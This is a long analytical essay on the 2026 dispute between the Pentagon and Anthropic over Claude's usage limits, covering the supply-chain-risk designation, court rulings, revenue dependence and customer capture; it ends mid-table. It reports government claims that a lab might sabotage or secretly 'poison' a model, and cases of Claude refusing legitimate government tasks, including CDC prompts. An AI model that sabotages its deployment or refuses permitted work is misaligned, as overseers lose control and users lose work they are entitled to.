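At the end of the meeting, Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

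The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it can remove usage limits from an AI contract. Even a successful order would have helped the Pentagon more with existing models than with future ones. Anthropic's two bans were only contractual, so lifting them on the copies of Claude Gov that the Pentagon already had would have taken no engineering. Getting a good successor from an unwilling company would be much harder, because officials can't easily tell whether its engineers are doing their best work.

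The two threats imply contradictory things about Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth's position can be defended only in part. The military's heavy dependence on a supplier can make that supplier dangerous, and an official who distrusts it might want either to control it or to get rid of it. But someone who feared sabotage would hardly want to force the suspected saboteur to keep building models for the military.

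The threats to exclude the lab and to compel it were consistent as bargaining moves, since both gave it more to lose by refusing. The more deeply a model is embedded, the harder it is for the government to remove, which makes exclusion a less attractive punishment. Compulsion becomes more attractive because it lets the government keep the model. The Pentagon chose exclusion when xAI had just signed and OpenAI was about to. A lab with no close rival has more reason to worry about being compelled.

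### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that time, he wrote, "major civil and criminal consequences" would follow.

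A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made no exception for business unrelated to the military. Taken literally, the order would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from offering Claude to a bank.

In court, the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose this ban and did not defend it. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and in March a government lawyer declined to agree to an injunction against it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. A lab can therefore lose business because of an order with no legal basis while its customers wait for a court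 to rule.

### One designation, two statutes

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, two business days after his post. He relied on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording. The table takes the text of section 3252 from Lin's quotation and the text of section 4713 from the D.C. Circuit's judgment, which is in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file.

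| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | A law Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who might cause the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, taking data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
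| **Where a supplier can challenge it** | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both statutes require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth stated that none was available, but Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered any. Before 2 March, the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic in two years of using Claude.

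The risk assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken them over for AI after a reorganization. A private company's negotiator can also call a supplier untrustworthy, but that opinion doesn't bar the supplier from other companies' contracts.

### The June export order

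A government can use export controls to restrict a lab's sales that are unrelated to a military contract. The June 2026 export order restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it was unrelated to Anthropic's usage terms. Export controls would be imprecise in a contract dispute, since the order also cut off some NSA analysts. But a lab negotiating with the Pentagon knows, even if nobody mentions it, that the same administration can restrict its best product.

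### How integration became a legal argument

Michael argued for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

Michael's reasoning depended on integration. The military can ignore a company that only objects to how it fights, but Claude was inside systems the military was using, and Anthropic trained each new version. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He said this risk grew during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, asked in his view for an "approval role" in operations, and took the dispute to the press.

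Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach deployed copies of Claude undermined the claim about sabotage during an operation, and the government changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only updates. By the time Lin ruled in August, government lawyers were saying that real-time access was "not [the Department of War's] true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model.

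The government's later argument was stronger because it didn't require Anthropic to have access to deployed models. A military that relies on a model needs new versions to keep up with its enemies, and it can't fully inspect the choices the vendor makes in training each one. But the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model; the only difference was that the government did not trust Anthropic.

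### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of principles that includes, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". An officer might reasonably not want military equipment to have these. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. No one can test a large model on every possible request, so a commander can't be sure how a model trained this way will respond in a situation nobody foresaw.

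The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI or refuse to pay for it, but the public has no such control over a lab's chief executive. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Someone who likes Anthropic's two bans might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend an ally, as Musk did when he denied Ukraine Starlink coverage near Crimea.

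Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses of its product. On this view, a vendor should settle its moral doubts before its product becomes part of a system that soldiers depend on.

Anthropic replied that it had not tried to run military operations. Amodei said the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit Claude's use on a case-by-case basis. The company also told the court that it could not alter deployed models, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else if it disliked the two bans. Lin agreed that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

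This is a good answer as long as another vendor can do the job, because a company that refuses to sell something easily available elsewhere hasn't decided anything for the military. But if only one model can do a particular task, its maker can prevent the military from doing it by refusing, at least until a rival catches up. The democratic argument therefore gets stronger as a lab becomes harder to replace, which is also when the lab has the most power to enforce its terms.

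Even at its strongest, the argument doesn't justify everything the government did. It supports switching away from Claude, paying for a second supplier, or asking Congress to require AI vendors to accept every lawful use, but not making the Treasury give up Claude or barring a defense contractor from using it for civilian work.

### What the courts decided

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the contractor ban, the section 3252 designation and agencies' enforcement of Trump's order. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported that she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let the government brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers.

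On 8 April, a D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The military's need for AI counted against Anthropic because it made the judges more reluctant to interfere.

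The same three judges heard arguments in May. Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented. Lin had ruled against the section 3252 designation a month earlier.

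| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Can openly stated contract limits make a supplier a risk?** | No, because section 3252 is aimed at covert acts | Yes, because section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive |
| **Updates** | The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it | Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude support a finding of risk |
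| **Trust** | Distrust of a critic is not a reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon could act on its doubt that Claude would "perform as needed and intended" |
| **Retaliation for speech** | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Notice** | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

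The courts split partly because they were applying different statutes. Section 4713 covers what "any person" might do, and the majority gave its verbs their plain dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product could simply mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, criticizes the ruling for turning a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

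Henderson thought Congress wrote the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. The text partly supports both sides. Congress put the word "maliciously" before only one item in its list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and a reader would normally expect it to mean something similar. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind count against the majority's use of a dictionary.

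Henderson also warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This would penalize labs for having working safeguards. OpenAI's plan to run its own filters fits this description better than Anthropic's purely contractual bans did. OpenAI is safe for now because the Pentagon accepted its terms, but the Pentagon could later decide they are unreasonable.

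The two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. They acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Henderson did not decide this question because she thought the statute didn't authorize the designation.

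Lin pointed out that the two bans had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael's memo also listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The government's later argument weakened its case too, because if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, signing the clause would not have removed that fear.

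Katsas's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. It is less persuasive about the ban on contractors' civilian dealings with Anthropic, which would not have made Claude more reliable in battle. Lin had to judge that ban and Trump's order as well as a designation, so she had stronger evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic.

Lin's view of notice drew on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. In August, that court had faulted the Pentagon for how it labeled the Chinese technology company Hesai a "Chinese military company". Lin read the case to mean the government must normally give notice before it labels a company a security risk. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice if it finds an urgent national security interest, and Katsas held that the Pentagon had then given Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

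Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending on 20 November. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation remains in force.

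### How large the penalty was

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government didn't rebut the estimate, but Anthropic prepared it for a lawsuit and had an incentive to make it large. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of the two-year Pentagon agreement.

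What followed was much smaller, as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell. The table relies on Lin's August order, except for the date by which the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

| Source of revenue | What the government threatened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Loss of all business | Claude gone by October |
| Other federal agencies | A permanent ban | Several cut off access within hours or days; Lin suspended the ban after 27 days |
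| Military contractors | No dealings with Anthropic at all | Many looked for ways to stop relying on Claude; Lin suspended the general ban |
| Other companies | No direct ban on those without military business | More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the risks; no count of how many left |

Civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models within days, a step that took the Pentagon seven months, so the government could impose this part of the penalty almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not know how much it relied on the model. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff could no longer use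 Anthropic's models.

Contractors also began to move away from Anthropic. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", but they were writing in support of Anthropic and gave no total.

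The government answered that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen, and that no agency had yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin gave this little weight because much of the growth came after her injunction. She was right that later growth couldn't show the full ban's effect. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout that period, so the growth is some evidence that exclusion from Pentagon work alone did not cripple Anthropic. Most of the billions at stake probably depended on the wider bans, which lasted less than four weeks.

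When Anthropic refused on 26 February, it couldn't know that a court would act so quickly. Suppose it thought it would lose $2 billion if the measures survived, and that there was a one in four chance they would. The expected loss would be $500 million, two and a half times the most it could earn from the contract. The threat was therefore expensive even if Anthropic's lawyers thought they would probably win.

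Unless the full court reverses the September judgment, the next lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks an exclusion that judges have upheld. MeriTalk reported that the designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, a far narrower ban than Hegseth announced. But some companies may go further than the law requires, which could add to a lab's losses. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

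## How large customers change a lab's own terms

A large customer may not need to threaten a lab to change the lab's terms. A lab that wants to keep the customer can relax its rules on its own, one exception at a time. This kind of customer capture would weaken the lab's safety terms even if the lab never lost an open dispute over them.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Sociologists have a simple theory of such relationships. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He argued that this power equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if it cares more about something A can provide, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere. The same holds in the other direction, which gives two equations:

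power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The Pentagon becomes more dependent on Anthropic when it builds its work around Claude. But Anthropic also becomes more dependent on the Pentagon if it trains special models for the military, gets security clearances for its staff and starts to count on the contract. Emerson stressed that even when two sides are equally powerful, each can still exert "profound control" over the other. A lab that considers only how hard it would be for its customer to switch will therefore overestimate its own bargaining power.

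The weaker side can try to reduce its dependence, or it can change its values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson called "cost reduction". In his dated example, a young woman with strict morals badly wants to go out with a man who is also seeing other people. If she decides her morals were too strict, his demands stop troubling her, but she depends on him as much as before, so she is just as exposed to his next demand. A lab may be doing something similar if it starts to consider a ban naive soon after its best customer objects to it.

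Emerson also listed four changes that would restore the balance. For a lab that depends too heavily on one customer, they are:

- The lab cares less about what the customer offers.
- The lab finds other customers.
- The customer comes to value the lab's model more.
- The customer loses its other suppliers.

Deep integration can make a customer value the model more. If all labs imposed the same limits, the customer could not switch to another lab for the forbidden use.

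Jaquette notes in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* that Emerson's work became the basis for resource dependence theory. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed that theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organizations adapt to whoever controls the resources they need. How much of a resource an organization uses matters, but so does whether it could carry on without it. An office, for example, spends little on electricity but can hardly work without it. They expected an organization to resist a demand more easily when outsiders can't see whether it has complied, or when other groups it depends on want the opposite.

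### Suppliers with a few large customers

US companies generally have to report any customer that brings in at least 10% of their revenue, so researchers can compare suppliers that rely on a few buyers with suppliers that have many. *Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) scored each supplier by squaring each major customer's share of its sales and adding the squares. A supplier that makes half its sales to one company scores 0.25 for that customer, while one that makes a tenth of its sales to each of two companies scores 0.02.

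Patatoukas found that suppliers that rely on a few big customers earned higher returns, the opposite of what we would expect if large customers squeezed their suppliers. These suppliers lose bargaining power but gain more from efficiency, according to strategy+business' *Suppliers Benefit from Having Just a Few Big Customers*.

The study left out suppliers that were losing money, which are probably the least able to refuse a bad deal. In *Essays in Corporate Diversification*, Park (2014) found that customer concentration helped profitable suppliers but hurt younger, less profitable ones.

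Anthropic has traits of both groups. It was founded only in 2021, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to lose a large customer.

Neither study measured whether customers changed their suppliers' rules. A supplier may earn good profits from a large customer because it has adapted to that customer's wishes, and those profits then give it a reason to keep adapting, so Patatoukas's result is compatible with capture.

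### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

If the Pentagon captured Anthropic, it did so while providing only a small share of the company's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Spread evenly over its two years, the Pentagon agreement would come to at most $75 million in nine months, or about 0.2% of that revenue.

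Most of the other shares in the table come from the papers Anthropic filed in October and November 2026 to go public. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, summarized the November figures. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) relays the 2025 figure from an earlier confidential draft that Reuters obtained. The categories overlap.

| Source of revenue | Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
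|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at its maximum | January–September 2026 | 0.2% |
| Each of the two largest customers | 2025 | 12% |
| Five largest customers together | January–September 2026 | About 25% |
| Sales through cloud marketplaces | January–June 2026 | 48% |
| Subscriptions | January–September 2026 | 21% |
| Customers Anthropic identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms | January–September 2026 | 5–7% |

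Anthropic's two largest customers of 2025, which it didn't name, each brought in about $550 million that year, more than twice what the Pentagon could have paid over two years. Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer, and no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The Pentagon's 0.2% leaves out Claude sold inside contractors' products, so the full military share was higher. The Pentagon could also indirectly affect much more of Anthropic's revenue. Cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The 2026 share was about $7.8 billion in six months, compared with at most $50 million from the Pentagon agreement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run these marketplaces, and all three sell to the Pentagon. When Hegseth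 tried to forbid military suppliers any dealings with Anthropic, he threatened sales that the company could hardly do without. As in Pfeffer and Salancik's electricity example, the Pentagon's own payments were a poor measure of how much Anthropic depended on its goodwill.

Ordinary businesses matter far more to Anthropic's revenue, and many can leave easily. Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic's contracts guaranteed it $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Its own spending was much less flexible, because it had agreed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic told investors that to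 meet such commitments it must "expand revenue rapidly". It has been offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel. Those contracts would also make it harder for customers to threaten to leave in a dispute over terms.

Anthropic's best-documented retreat under customer pressure in 2026 was over its data retention requirement, and the pressure came from businesses, not the military. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% at about the same time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the requirement among several possible reasons for the slowdown, along with disappointing models and strong competition. Anthropic preserved the purpose of the rule by finding other ways to have the data reviewed, but it gave up its own view of the data because customers wanted it to, which is close to capture.

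Enforcing existing terms can also cost a lab revenue, and Anthropic has much more money at stake in routine enforcement than it had in the Pentagon contract. Customers that it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in nine months, more than 20 times the Pentagon agreement's maximum for the same period. That figure combines breaches of safety terms with purely commercial ones. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, but it didn't estimate how much of this revenue it might lose.

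### How a customer's wishes reach the people who write the terms

Revenue affects the whole company, but a customer can also gain influence through particular teams and people.

A team that builds a product for the government succeeds when the government uses it, so it sees a model's refusal of a customer's request as a fault to fix. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer one such product, Claude Gov, to all three branches of government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Such a team will often be right that a refusal is a fault, as when the ordinary commercial Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But it may hear much more about refusals that block good work than about the misuse that other refusals prevent.

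Staff with security clearances can have similar influence. They may know about a threat that makes a limit look foolish, and colleagues without clearance can't check what they say about it. Cleared staff also have a personal reason to stay on good terms with the government, because they need its approval to keep their clearances.

Labs have also brought in people from the agencies they sell to. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. A year later Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council that included former senators and senior defense and intelligence officials. People with this background may sympathize with the customer, but they also know how an agency might get around a badly worded ban. Nakasone joined OpenAI five months after it removed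 its ban on military use, so his arrival can't explain that change.

Anthropic's investors could also pass on pressure from the Pentagon. Amazon reported investing $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google has an option to buy more shares. Both companies also sell Claude, compete with it and supply the computers it runs on. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. 龙 reports that Anthropic told investors its partners' conflicts of interest could affect its access to that computing power. Cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which may affect how hard they promote Claude.

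An investor that sells to the Pentagon would benefit if Anthropic accepted terms the Pentagon liked. Neither Amazon nor Google is publicly known to have asked it to.

### The record of military terms

If integration causes capture, labs can be expected to loosen their terms after the military becomes an important customer. The table lists the main changes and each lab's military work at the time. The source for Anthropic's 2026 terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the earlier wording comes from the labs' published policies.

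| Date | Lab | Change in terms | Military work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Analyzing drone footage for Project Maven |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed "military and warfare" from its banned uses; kept a ban on using its service to "develop or use weapons" | A cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
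| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence; kept bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations" | Agencies starting to use Claude |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped the 2018 pledge | Cloud contracts, but no deal yet for Gemini on classified systems |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | Claude Gov in use for ten months |
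| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Agreed to drop most remaining limits, but refused on two | The only model on the Pentagon's classified networks |

OpenAI removed its military ban about 18 months before its Pentagon contract and two years before its deal for classified systems. The company said the old wording had made it unclear whether projects like the one with DARPA were allowed. Google dropped its pledge 14 months before its own classified deal. Neither company was giving in to a military customer that had built its work around the company's models.

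They may have been preparing to win such a customer. Emerson's definition of dependence covers this because it includes hopes for what the other side could provide. But a lab can want military business before any integration takes place, so these two changes are not evidence that integration erodes terms.

Anthropic's record is better explained by capture, because its military terms loosened as the military used Claude more. In 2024 it made a narrow exception for intelligence analysis but kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations". By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations. This change may be smaller than it seems, because Anthropic may never have considered lawful military operations malicious.

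When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its limits, the company agreed to drop more of them, but Judge Lin's order doesn't list which ones. The two sides never signed the new contract, so the concessions may not have taken effect.

Anthropic could reply that it dropped rules that made no sense for an army and kept the two it believed in. A policy for the general public has to account for criminal users, while a contract with a known government agency doesn't. On 15 January Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not trying to second-guess military operations.

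This explains which limits Anthropic kept, but not why it waited for a demand before dropping the others. If those had never suited a military customer, Anthropic could have removed them during the first year of use. It probably dropped them when it did because of pressure from the Pentagon, though it used its own judgment about which limits to keep.

### Security beliefs, competition and politics

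Four labs relaxed their military rules within 13 months. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies in November 2024, after Anthropic's exceptions and before Google's decision, although its policy banned military use. These companies had very different amounts of military business, so dependence on an existing customer is unlikely to explain all four changes.

The labs' leaders may have changed their minds about security. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and China was catching up in AI. When Google dropped its pledge, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei had argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies should use AI to gain a military advantage over authoritarian rivals.

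Such beliefs are convenient for a company that wants defense contracts, so they could be an example of Emerson's cost reduction. One test is whether a lab's leaders also hold beliefs that their customer dislikes. Amodei's January 2026 essay called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies". Someone whose views had simply drifted towards the customer's would not have written that.

Anthropic also seems to have wanted more from the government than revenue. After releasing Mythos to selected organizations, it committed "substantial resources, at no cost to national security customers" to securing critical software, according to evidence it gave the court. It may have done this out of conviction, or to win back goodwill from a government that was punishing it. Either way, it cared about the relationship more than its small revenue from the Pentagon would suggest.

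Competition probably contributed too. Each lab that entered the military market made it harder for the others to stay out, and the order of the changes is consistent with labs following one another. But the changes could have come in the same order if each lab was independently reacting to the same events. The evidence for competition is stronger in 2026, when rivals signed contracts that Anthropic had refused.

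Political pressure could explain the timing of some of these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic made their early changes under President Biden, whose administration encouraged agencies to adopt AI but didn't threaten labs that kept limits. Google made its decision 15 days after President Trump's second inauguration and may have wanted to please the new administration. By the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon was openly demanding that Anthropic remove its limits. From then on, political pressure can't be separated from customer pressure, because a government that buys AI can apply both.

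### Staff letters

Google's employees forced the clearest change of course. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The concession cost Google little, since an executive had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's yearly revenue. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir.

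Staff pressure achieved less in later disputes. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of workers over protests against a cloud contract with Israel. Two years later, an employee petition failed to stop Google's classified deal with the Pentagon. Google staff had earlier asked for limits like Anthropic's. That request may have influenced the weak wording on surveillance and weapons that Google proposed, but nobody has shown that it did.

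OpenAI is a better example of outside and inside pressure working together. It amended its Pentagon contract soon after the backlash began, so the backlash probably caused the change, though we can't tell from the timing how much was due to staff or to users. Critics got better wording, but OpenAI kept the deal.

### The surge of consumer support

A shift of users to Claude, like the one that followed OpenAI's deal, can easily bring in more money than a military contract. A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month, so about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year would bring in $100 million, the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid in that time. That number of subscribers equals about 1% of the roughly 40 million smaller customers Anthropic had by September.

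Those subscribers can't have caused Anthropic's refusal, because they came after it. Anthropic might have hoped for public support, but it couldn't have known how much it would get. The surge may matter more the next time a lab has to choose, since executives now know that users can reward a refusal.

Consumers give a lab another source of revenue, which in Emerson's terms reduces its dependence on any large buyer. But consumers can only react to what they know about. Users could read OpenAI's red lines on its website and complain about the gaps. They are much less likely to hear of a new exception in a classified contract, so a lab could relax its military terms without losing their support.

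Other customers may dislike a lab's quarrel with the government. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies have to list such risks even when they are unlikely, so the warnings are not evidence that many customers have left.

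### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's corporate structure is meant to protect its leaders from investors who want more profit. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake. A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Business partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

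New shareholders will therefore find it hard to make Anthropic relax its terms, even though the company hoped to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion from the shares it was selling, at the prices in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a partner without a vote still has influence if Anthropic relies on it for computing power and sales.

There is no public evidence that this structure changed Anthropic's decision in the Pentagon dispute. The founders' special share can't have done so, because Anthropic planned to issue it only shortly before the share sale. The trust already existed, but it has not publicly claimed any part in the refusal. Amodei may have refused because he and his colleagues believed in the two bans, and they could also have refused in a company with ordinary shares, as long as investors let them.

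Protecting a company's leaders from shareholders also protects them if they give in to a large customer. The trust could replace directors who did so, but its founding purpose is much broader than defending particular usage limits. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He reads the filing as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. On that reading, Anthropic's employees would have a formal power that Google's letter writers lacked, though many Anthropic employees also own shares that would lose value if a refusal drove away the company's largest customers.

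## How labs use their power over customers who depend on them

A corporate structure that protects a lab's leaders from shareholders leaves them free to enforce safety terms but doesn't make them do so. They could instead use their power over a dependent customer to charge more or hold back a competitor. They could also put less effort into making their own product safe, because the customer is unlikely to leave.

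### How lock-in can lower a vendor's safety effort

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how much effort an AI vendor puts into safety when its customer can't easily switch. A regulator can fine the vendor for harm, but only if someone has evidence. Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system will be to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm.
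2. The customer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. If it does, it builds its work around the system and chooses how closely to monitor it.
3. The system may cause harm. Easier auditing and closer monitoring both raise the chance of usable evidence.

The customer adopts the system only if it meets a fixed minimum of auditability, such as a certification standard. The vendor discloses only enough to meet that minimum, because more openness would cost money and make fines more likely. Its documents can therefore look fine while it does too little to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

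The customer monitors the system because evidence of harm helps it recover some of its losses. A vendor has less reason to compensate a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave. Burnat and Davidson represent this by dividing the share of losses the customer can recover by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. Evidence is worth half as much to the customer when s = 1 as it would be if switching were free, and a tenth as much when s = 9. The customer therefore monitors less, so the vendor expects fewer fines and puts less effort into prevention.

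In the worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. Burnat and Davidson set the minimum auditability at 0.2 and most other quantities at 1, which leaves two equations:

m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + a

Here m is the customer's monitoring, e is the vendor's prevention effort (at most 0.6), and a is the strength of any independent audit. Expected harm is 0.6 − e.

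| Setting | s | a | Monitoring | Prevention | Expected harm |
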